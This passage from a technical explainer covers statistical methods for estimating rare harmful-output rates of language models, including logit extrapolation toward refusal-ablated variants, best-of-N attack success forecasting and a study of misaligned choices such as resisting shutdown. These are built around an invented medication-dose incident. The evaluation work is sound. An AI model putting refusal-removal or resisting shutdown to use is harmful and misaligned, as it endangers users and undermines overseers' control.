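The saving of 156 is exceptional. Voting removes random errors and leaves the questions the model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. Most products generate one answer rather than voting over several, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method may work less well without voting. They also report the result from the best of several batch sizes, and an investigator wouldn't know in advance which size to choose.

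Even when failures cluster strongly, the saving may be small. In the juggling problem, 18% of the failures fell outside the 2/7 cluster. If these are spread evenly over the other versions, no proposal based on that slot can estimate them more efficiently than uniform sampling, which limits the overall saving to a factor of about 1/0.18, or 5.6. The reported savings for that model and template range from 2.4 to 5.4 times.

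Most of the failure rates the paper measures are well above the five-nines level in its title, which is one failure in 100,000. On template 0 with 16 votes, for example, the rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The list of slot values that cause the failures is more useful to an investigator than the rates.

### Using these methods after an incident

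An investigator could turn the dose prompt into a template in the same way, with slots for the medicine, the patient's age and weight, and the unit of weight. Users don't choose these values uniformly, so their failure rate would differ from the template's. Suppose the template fails on one in 10,000 versions, and 80% of the failures come from the 5% of versions that give the weight in pounds. Versions in pounds then fail at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻³ and the rest at about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 40% of users give the weight in pounds, the failure rate among all users is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than six times the template's. The operator's logs could supply the real proportions for each slot, but no template covers everything people type.

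ITGIS and MHIS both need the probability of every input, which is a serious obstacle because there is no agreed formula for the probability of a real prompt. ARC suggests using another language model to generate the inputs. The investigator could then compute each prompt's probability by exact scoring, but the resulting failure rate would apply to simulated users rather than real users.

GLD, QLD and Parulekar and Liu's method need only a sample of inputs, so an investigator could run them on prompts drawn at random from the logs. In the greedy dose case, the software would run the assistant on each of these prompts until it was about to state a number, record the last hidden state, and estimate how often a dangerous number would rank highest. Nobody has published a test of this on real prompts, or on a language model with more than four layers. The approach also works only when the failure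 depends on a single output token. ARC concedes that a simple filter could block a dangerous token, and that the more worrying failures involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

The choice of distribution also determines what an estimate means. To catch a model that behaves well only during testing, ARC proposes a distribution wide enough to include, with some small probability, anything the model might encounter in use. A reliable estimate above zero would then show that the failure can happen. The size of the estimate would depend on how the testers built the distribution, so multiplying it by the number of monthly users would not give the expected number of failures.

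If the assistant samples its replies at random, as in the original dose case, the investigator can often estimate the failure rate by averaging the dangerous number's exact probability over, say, 10,000 logged prompts, without extrapolating from hidden states. But as with reasoning traces, a few rare prompts may contribute much of the failure rate, and the sample may miss them. If one prompt in 100,000 has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous dose, such prompts add 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate, half the rate in the dose case. A sample of 10,000 prompts would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

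## Extrapolating from conditions where the failure is common

A sample with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate. The methods in this section measure the failure's probability under conditions where it is common, track how that probability changes as the conditions approach the real ones, and extend the trend to the target model. GLD and QLD do something similar with a model's logits and activations. Extrapolating failure probabilities can require far fewer replies than counting failures, but it assumes that the trend holds across a range where nobody has measured it.

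### Blending the target with a less safe variant

Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced Logit Path Extrapolation in May 2026. It requires a second, less safe version of the target model with the same vocabulary of tokens. They used an "abliterated" model, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing requests. At each step, the software runs both models on the text so far and blends their raw scores for every possible next token:

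z = α × z_target + (1 − α) × z_variant

The method draws each token from the blend and adds it to the text. At α = 0 the replies come from the variant, and at α = 1 they come from the target. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α, as long as the rate isn't close to 1.

A straight line is plausible when the failure depends on one token. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows that, for a fixed preceding text, the log-odds between any two next tokens change exactly linearly as one model is blended into another. But the failure rate for whole replies is the sum of many replies' probabilities, which change at different speeds, so its logarithm need not follow a straight line.

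To find where to measure, the software starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten replies at each step, until at least half of the ten fail. It then moves back towards the target, drawing a larger batch at each step, and stops when a batch contains no failures. Suppose an investigator does this for the dose assistant, using batches of 100 and a variant that often gives the dangerous dose.

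| α | Failures in 100 replies | log₁₀ of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 61 | Left out (above 50%) |
| 0.35 | 32 | −0.49 |
| 0.40 | 13 | −0.89 |
| 0.45 | 5 | −1.30 |
| 0.50 | 2 | −1.70 |
| 0.55 | 0 | Stop |

The least-squares line through the four usable points is log₁₀(rate) = 2.33 − 8.05α. At α = 1 it gives −5.73, or a failure rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, close to the true rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The whole procedure takes 740 replies.

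That result was lucky, because if the batch at α = 0.50 had contained four failures instead of two, the estimate would have been 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, thirteen times higher. When the true failure rate at that point is 2%, a batch contains four or more failures about one time in seven. The stopping rule also tends to raise the estimate, because a batch near the end of the line enters the fit only if it contains a failure.

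Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using the 200 standard harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100, then sampled 100,000 replies to each and divided the requests into those the model complied with at least once and those it never complied with. They then measured how well the two groups could be told apart from a small number of replies, using the probability that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the score of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. Because each blended reply requires running two models, the reduction in computation would be closer to 15 times.

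This test measures only whether the estimates are in the right order, so the score would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline used the abliterated model alone as its proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the importance weights even. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats importance sampling with a well-tuned proposal.

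Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs another model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. Finding such a model could be hard in the dose case, because removing a model's refusals may not make it worse at pharmacology. A version of the model from before its medical training might work better.

### When the variant fails in different words

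One commenter on the method asked what happens if the variant and the target fail differently. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The target calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the variant says "numbskull" all the time and "buffoon" almost never. Blending in more of the variant makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so extrapolating back to the target gives an insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is eleven times higher.

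This is under-coverage again, and it can't be detected from how well the line fits. The rate departs from the line only near the target, where "buffoon" becomes the more common insult and failures are too rare for anyone to observe the change.

Reichherzer and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters by measuring the error in the rate itself. (Pernice and Aranguri contributed to the early work, so the test isn't fully independent.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever the tokens are. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information.

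Instead of blending towards an existing unsafe model, they reverse the fine-tuning and keep going. For each possible next token u, let d(u) be its log-probability before the fine-tuning minus its log-probability after. The amplified model is

ln p_s(u) = ln p_before(u) + s × d(u) − constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting s = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, s = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning, and larger values make the suppressed failure more common.

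They also replace the fitted line with a single batch. The slope of the log failure rate at any s equals the average, over the failures sampled there, of how fast each failure's own log-probability changes with s. The software can compute that speed from the token probabilities it already has, by adding up over the reply

d(chosen token) − average of d under the amplified model

At s = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies to the token-comparison task failed (12.1%). The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.6 (an invented value), its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

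For 37 of 41 targets, which had failure rates down to about 10⁻⁵, the estimate fell within a factor of three of a direct count. On 32 of the simpler targets, the median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four smaller batches with the same total number of judged replies. The method also samples a few thousand replies per task to decide where to measure, but these don't need judging.

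The targets most relevant to the objection are complete functions, which can fail in several ways. In the table, "shared failures" is the proportion of the target's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal.

| Task and training step | Rate by counting | Shared failures | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
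|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File loading, step 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File loading, step 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Signed-token check, step 6 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, step 8 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

Extrapolation was clearly better where the two models' failures barely overlapped, and usually worse where they overlapped almost completely. But this is weak evidence against the commenter's objection. The top three rows are based on 21, 5 and 8 observed failures, and one of the estimates is eight times too low. Every failure counted in the two file-loading rows came from a program that used the safe loader but mishandled an error. The fine-tuning targeted the choice of loader, so amplification mainly brings back the unsafe loader,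 and the close match at step 8 may be a coincidence.

The distance of the extrapolation matters too. If the log failure rate curves by at most C per unit squared between the measurement and the target, Reichherzer and colleagues show that

error in ln(rate) ≤ error at the measured point + distance × error in slope + C × distance² / 2

If the distance is 5.5 and C is only 0.1, the last term alone allows a factor of 4.5. The batch can be used to estimate the curvature only where it was drawn, not between there and the target.

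Measuring where failures are too common is also a mistake, because the line flattens as the rate approaches 1. On one task the amplified model failed 698 times in 1,024, and extrapolating from there would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues now give no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, but they added that rule after collecting the reference counts for this task. All of their results come from one model writing short pieces of code.

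### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends a trend across prompts instead of across models. It uses an evaluation of m prompts to predict how high the worst prompt's failure rate will be when users send a larger number, n. The worst of a million prompts is likely to have a higher failure rate than the worst of a thousand. Anthropic's article of the same title compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

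The method starts with the failure probability p of each evaluation prompt and converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of S becomes a straight line:

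ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (The formula as printed in their paper has the wrong sign in front of b.) Their reason for expecting the Gumbel pattern is an analogy with the way a language model's loss falls during training, so the experiments have to carry the argument.

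Suppose that in the dose case one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9, and under the formula it does so again with every tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore exceed 10⁻⁶·⁷⁵, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻⁵·⁰⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Among the assistant's 50 million monthly prompts, the worst has a forecast failure probability of about 0.5%. That forecast extrapolates over almost five orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three.

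From the same line, they forecast the fraction of prompts above a chosen failure probability, and the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The second is closer to what an injured user or a regulator would ask about. It can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts about each, and Jones and colleagues computed the probability that several Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

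| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel | Average error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50. For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

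A second set of experiments gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions on matters such as whether to resist being shut down. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 0.5, and in those cases the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

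The fixed sentence is the weakest part of the main experiments. Scoring it takes little compute, but an answer that names the same ingredients in a different order doesn't count, and a prompt can score highly because it invites that particular phrasing. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and checked it by sampling 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a key ingredient anywhere in the text. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude. This small error is reassuring about the shape of the tail, but sampling on this scale can't measure probabilities much below one in 500, and looking for a keyword is still a crude way to judge replies.

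In the dose case, an investigator could base the score on the probability that the first dose in the reply is dangerous, instead of on a fixed sentence. For failures that need a judge, Angell and colleagues use importance-sampling estimates for each prompt in the same kind of forecast.

### Prompts of a kind the evaluation lacks

A better definition of failure doesn't help if the evaluation misses a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, as a small sample of logged prompts can. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them can be far too low.

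Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this error from two others, random noise in the top scores and curvature in the tail. A missing kind of prompt lowers the forecast, while noise usually raises it when the line uses ten scores, and curvature can move it either way. They also tested the forecast on real user messages that a moderation system had marked as toxic, defining failure as a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 evaluation prompts, the worst prompt's actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This comparison is unfavorable to the method because 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and each figure comes from the number of user prompts at which that model's forecast did worst. Still, errors in the same direction on eleven models are unlikely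 to be due to chance.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail is easier to forecast, which doesn't help with a failure that has already happened. An investigator can't add the incident prompt to the evaluation set, because nobody chose it at random, but can compare its failure probability with the forecast, a check that a developer lacks. If the forecast for the worst of 50 million prompts is 10⁻⁶ and the incident prompt fails once in 1,000 replies, there is something the forecast doesn't account for.

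*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict the percentage of requests that will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error is 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The method needs only text replies, but the fitted curve applies only to the set of requests used to fit it.

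### What an extrapolated rate is worth

Counting and importance sampling give the correct failure rate on average, provided that the judge labels outputs correctly and the proposal can produce every failure. Extrapolation has no such guarantee, because the trend may change beyond the measured points. If it does, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error, and a confidence interval around the fitted line accounts only for noise in the measured points.

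But extrapolation can give an estimate when the alternatives can't. In the dose case, 740 ordinary replies would contain no dangerous dose about 99.9% of the time, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.4%. The line fitted to the same number of replies gave a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ with two more failures in one batch. Either estimate is a better guide to the failure rate than 0.4%, though neither is reliable enough to settle a dispute with the company.

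Counting failures can also help to choose between the two estimates. If the investigator runs the target 500,000 times and sees no dangerous dose, the failure rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, which rules out the higher estimate but not the lower one.

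## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

The surest way to check an estimated failure rate is to run the target model until enough failures appear, but investigators use the methods above because doing that would take too much compute. They can instead run checks that need less compute, starting with the replies they have already sampled.

### The failures and their weights

The first check is to count the failures in the sample. Beh, Flayac and colleagues point out in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) that if a fraction r of the proposal's replies fail, the chance that n replies include no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.002 and 1,600 replies, that chance is 4%. A sample of that size would contain about three failures on average, which would give a relative error of more than 50% even if their weights were all equal.

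Weights are rarely equal, so the next check is how much of the total comes from the largest one. Suppose a sample contains five failures, four with a weight of 10⁻⁶ and one with a weight of 6 × 10⁻⁶. The largest weight makes up 60% of the total, so the estimate would fall by more than half without that reply.

The effective sample size summarises all the weights in one number. For the failures in a sample, it is

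n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²)

In the example, n_eff is 10²/(4 × 1² + 6²) = 2.5, so the five failures count as 2.5 equally weighted ones. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√n_eff, or 63% here. The importance-sampling calculation for the dose case had 480 failures whose weights had a coefficient of variation of 2, so its effective sample size is 480/(1 + 2²) = 96. This gives the 10% error found earlier.

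The sums used to compute effective sample size should include only the failures. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, Weighted Ensemble with random groups had the highest effective sample size, 4,085 compared with about 750 for the other methods, yet 91% of its runs returned zero. The 4,085 can't have been computed from failures alone, because only about 0.1% of the samples, or 14 per run, were failures.

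The results of steering on harmful requests show the check working as intended.

| Category | Failures per run | Effective sample size | Error of the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 24 | 5.9 | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 19 | 4.7 | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 4 | 1.0 | 129% |

An investigator who saw an effective sample size of 1 would know not to rely on the last estimate, even without the reference count that exposed the error.

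### When the weights look healthy and the estimate is wrong

A proposal can pass all of these checks and still miss half of the failure rate. In the earlier example, the proposal almost never produces doses in tablets, which make up half of the target's failures. A sample of 1,600 replies would have an effective sample size of 96, but the estimate would be 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Yang and colleagues note that failures missing from the sample can make the true variation in the weights arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high.

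The usual standard error has the same weakness, since it comes from the same sample. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however poorly the proposal matches the target. The sample sizes in the proof are impractically large (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But in a small example, they simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

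They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. This is a strict standard, because a share of 1% guarantees an effective sample size of at least 100. It can still fail, as they show with an example much like the tablets. Suppose the proposal gives each of a million replies equally often, while the target gives one of them half the time and the rest equally often. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing that one reply. All the observed weights are then equal, and the largest makes up only 0.01% of the total, even though the sample misses half of the target's probability.

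### How many samples importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also work out how large the sample has to be. To estimate a small failure rate μ to within a small fraction of itself, the number of replies has to be roughly

n ≈ exp(L), where L is the average of ln(w/μ) over the target model's own failures

L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target's failures and the proposal. The formula gives the point at which importance sampling starts to work, but reaching a 10% error takes more samples. The formula is reliable only if ln(w/μ) is close to its average for most failures.

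The tablet example breaks that condition. We can simplify the arithmetic by giving every failure in milligrams a weight of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ and every failure in tablets a weight of 10. Then ln(w/μ) is 0.5 for milligrams and 15.4 for tablets. The average is 8.0, which gives a sample size of exp(8.0), or about 2,900 replies. A sample of that size has a 0.03% chance of containing a tablet failure. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem accounts for this by adding a margin to the exponent for the spread of ln(w/μ), which here is almost as large as the average.

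Beh and colleagues use an exact condition instead of the average. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on the true rate if and only if the weight of a failure drawn from the target model becomes negligible compared with n × μ. For the tablets, w/μ is 5 million, so n has to be well above 5 million. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 250 million replies, five times as many as counting would need.

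An investigator already has one failure from the target model, the reply that caused the incident, even though nobody can draw such failures on demand. Computing its weight takes one pass through each model. In the tablet example, the weights of the sampled failures add up to 0.0016. If the user's dose was in tablets, the recorded reply alone has a weight of around 10, so the proposal clearly misses that kind of failure.

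A recorded reply that passes this test is weaker evidence, because it would pass half the time even in this example. More recorded failures give stronger evidence: if ten all have small weights, and they are a random selection of the target's failures, we can be 95% confident that the proposal misses less than 26% of failures. In practice, recorded failures are more likely to be the ones that users noticed and complained about.

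### Repeating the estimate

Repeating the estimate with fresh random draws shows how noisy it is but can't reveal failures that every run misses. Ten runs of the tablet example would almost certainly all give about 10⁻⁶. In Liu and colleagues' test on illegal goods, five runs of twisted sequential Monte Carlo all returned zero, even though direct sampling put the failure rate at 0.25%. At that rate, directly sampling the same number of replies, 5,120, would have found about 13 failures.

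A second proposal built differently is a better test, but the investigator should compare the failures as well as the estimates. Suppose the second proposal favours tablets and almost never produces milligrams. The two estimates then agree at 10⁻⁶, which is half the true rate. Reading a few failures from each proposal would reveal the problem. The investigator can then pool the samples and compute each weight using the average of the two proposals' probabilities, as in a defensive mixture, which gives the correct 2 × 10⁻⁶.

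Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Two steered models may both miss the same failures, whereas Weighted Ensemble draws every token from the target model and its errors have other causes. But different methods can still err in the same direction. For disinformation, Liu and colleagues' four specialised methods gave average estimates between 1.2% and 2.2%, all below the 2.6% found by counting. All four were also too low for hate and harassment.

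### Trials on events of known probability

The investigator can also try the whole procedure on an event whose probability is known. For the dose assistant, this might be a slightly excessive dose that occurs once in 1,000 replies, which is common enough to count, or a rare word whose probability the software can compute from the token probabilities. The trial event should have several variants, as the real failure does, or the trial won't test coverage.

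Common events are also useful for choosing a method's settings. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ before testing it on rarer ones. They also found a bug in the public code for QLD that caused it to reject some valid solutions near a boundary. Fixing the bug made QLD more accurate than its developers had reported. An investigator's own code may contain similar bugs, and testing it on a problem with a known answer is a good way to find them.

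A trial needs many repeated estimates and a way to score them. The usual score is the average squared relative error, the mean of (estimate/μ − 1)². Yang and colleagues object that it treats overestimates and underestimates very differently. An underestimate scores at most 1, while an estimate 10 times too high scores 81 and one 100 times too high scores 9,801. The average can therefore depend on rare, huge overestimates that a trial is likely to miss.

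Suppose a procedure returns a tenth of the true rate 99.9% of the time and 900 times the true rate otherwise. It is correct on average, but a trial of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing only the low estimates. The average squared relative error in such a trial is 0.81, while the long-run value is about 800. Something similar happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments with the token "TheNitrome", which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates for this token were the worst of any token shown, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement over counting when measured by squared error.

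They use the quantile log error instead. For each estimate, they compute

|log₁₀(estimate / μ)|

and report the value that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. A score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The invented procedure scores 1 whether or not the trial happens to include one of its huge overestimates. With only 128 replies per estimate after training, Iterative Unalignment averaged 1.17 on GPT-2 Small for 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, which is a factor of about 15.

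The quantile log error leaves out the worst 5% of estimates, so a procedure that is wrong by a factor of a million once in 30 runs can still get a good score. An investigator who will run the procedure only once should also look at the worst results in the trial.

### Zero estimates and the cost of each kind of error

Finding no failures supports a different conclusion in importance sampling than in ordinary sampling. If 1,600 ordinary replies contain no failures, the rule of three puts the target's failure rate below 0.19% with 95% confidence. If 1,600 replies from a proposal contain none, the same rule limits only the proposal's failure rate, and the target's could be higher. If a defensive mixture draws 160 of the replies from the target, those 160 give an upper limit of about 1.9% on the target's rate. Without such a mixture, the investigator should report that the method found no failures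 and give no estimate.

Trials also have to score zeros somehow. Yang and colleagues count a zero as an infinite error. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura-Saito loss:

μ/estimate − ln(μ/estimate) − 1

This is also infinite at zero, and it penalises an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor. Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is:

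μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = estimate

The integral adds up the penalty between the true rate and the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near zero, so raising α increases the penalty for underestimates. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and the factor in front of the integral makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the event is common or rare. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura-Saito loss.

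The table gives scores for three possible estimates of the dose failure rate, which is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The last column uses α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², as in one of Parulekar and Liu's comparisons.

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Log error | Itakura-Saito | Shifted-Power Bregman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | About 1,500 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ (10 times too low) | 0.81 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
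| 6 × 10⁻⁵ (30 times too high) | 841 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

By squared error, the estimate of zero is almost as good as the tenfold underestimate. The Itakura-Saito loss is lower for the estimate that is 30 times too high, while the symmetric loss in the last column is lower for the one that is 10 times too low. For the same reason, the ranking of activation-space splitting and QLD in Parulekar and Liu's tests depended on which loss was used. It also depended on the inputs. On the two-layer model with α = 1.5, splitting had a loss of 13 and QLD 48 on the Python code, but splitting had 273 and QLD 66 on the hexadecimal characters.

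The choice of loss can decide which method scores best, so the investigator should choose the loss before the trial. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. At α = 3, the loss for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times the loss for a tenfold overestimate.

### Mistakes by the judge

All of these checks take the judge's decisions as correct. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction a of harmless replies and misses a fraction b of real failures, the rate of flagged replies is

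μ(1 − b) + (1 − μ)a

In the dose case, if a judge catches every harmful reply but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimated rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁴. This is 51 times the true rate, and 98% of the flagged replies are harmless. A larger sample or a better proposal would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the judge's error.

Subtracting the false alarms isn't practical either. To estimate the dose rate to within 10%, the investigator would have to know the false-alarm rate, a, to within 0.2% of its value, and measuring it that well would take about 2.5 billion harmless replies.

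Reading only the flagged replies takes much less time. A count of 50 million runs would produce about 5,100 of them, 100 of them dangerous, and the pharmacist could read them all in about 14 hours. Importance sampling leaves fewer to read. If the judge wrongly flags the proposal's harmless replies at the same rate, only about one in ten samples of 1,600 replies will contain a false alarm. Because a single false alarm can dominate the estimate, the pharmacist should start with the flagged replies that have the largest weights.

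If there are too many flagged replies to read, the investigator can sample some with probability proportional to weight and multiply the estimate by the fraction the pharmacist confirms. For example, if the estimate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the pharmacist confirms 170 of 200 sampled replies, the corrected estimate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶.

Missed failures are easier to find with importance sampling than with counting. Suppose the judge misses a fifth of the dangerous doses. In a count of 50 million runs, about 20 missed failures would be among nearly 50 million unflagged replies, and nobody would find them by reading. In the proposal's sample, 96 of the 1,216 unflagged replies would be dangerous, so the pharmacist would find about eight dangerous replies by reading 100 unflagged ones.

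### What to report

The report should give enough detail for a reader to repeat the estimate and see where it might be wrong. It should include every proposal and method the investigator tried, because someone who tries five and publishes one can pick whichever gives the answer they prefer. It should also state that the confidence interval covers only sampling error. The main entries for the invented dose case, with the two proposals pooled, might look like this.

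| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The reply recommends a single dose above the daily maximum, in any unit |
| Judge | A model flagged replies, and a pharmacist read every flagged reply and 100 unflagged ones |
| Prompt | The exact tokens the assistant read, including the operator's hidden instructions |
| Model and settings | Version of the weights, number format, engine, hardware, temperature, top-k and top-p |
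| Method | Importance sampling with 1,600 replies from each of two steered models |
| Estimate | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for this prompt, with a 95% interval from 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Checks passed | 960 failures with an effective sample size of 190; small weight for the recorded reply; 95% of trial estimates within a factor of 1.5 |
| Checks failed | The first steered model missed doses in tablets, so the investigator added the second |
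| Checks not done | No second method confirmed the rate, and no trial used an event rarer than 1 in 1,000 |

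## What can be estimated through an API without log-probabilities

Most outside investigators can't see a model's weights or its log-probabilities. They can only send prompts through the provider's API and read the text that comes back, so they can't calculate the exact probability of a reply. In the dose case, they could only estimate the probability of the exact reply the user received by sampling until it came up again. They would need about 700 billion calls for an even chance of seeing it once. With a 500-token prompt, those calls would cost about $28 million in batches on Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

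Importance sampling is usually impossible too. An investigator could add a careless instruction to the prompt and get dangerous doses in 30% of replies. But weighting those replies requires their probabilities with and without the instruction, which the API doesn't return. The investigator would learn what the failure looks like but not how often it normally happens. Importance sampling is possible when the proposal changes only which prompts the investigator sends. Kim and colleagues could compute weights for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite because their own software picked the prompts with known probabilities.

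### What providers still return

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 models return no log-probabilities, but some older models do. A developer confirmed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that requesting the 20 most probable tokens at each position worked on GPT-4.1 nano, and J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google defines its log-probabilities as those of the output tokens, so an investigator can't submit a harmful reply for scoring.

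If the product that failed runs on one of these older models, the lists may be enough to estimate the probability of a failure that depends on one token. The investigator samples ordinary replies to the incident prompt. For each reply, a program adds up the listed probabilities of dangerous numbers at every position up to and including the first dose. The average of these totals over many replies estimates the probability that the first dose is dangerous. The lists omit dangerous numbers ranked below 20th, so the true probability may be higher.

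Providers can withdraw access to log-probabilities overnight. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that log-probability requests to two Gemini 3 preview models had worked until that day and then returned an error. An investigator who has access to log-probabilities should therefore collect them as soon as possible after an incident.

Outsiders may not know the decoding settings either. A commenter in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspects that OpenAI's API may accept a developer's top-p value for newer GPT-5 models but ignore it and use 0.98. That setting would rule out the dangerous number in the simplified dose case, as 0.95 did. An investigator counting failures would correctly find none, but could not know that a setting was responsible or that changing it could bring the failure back.

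### What counting costs

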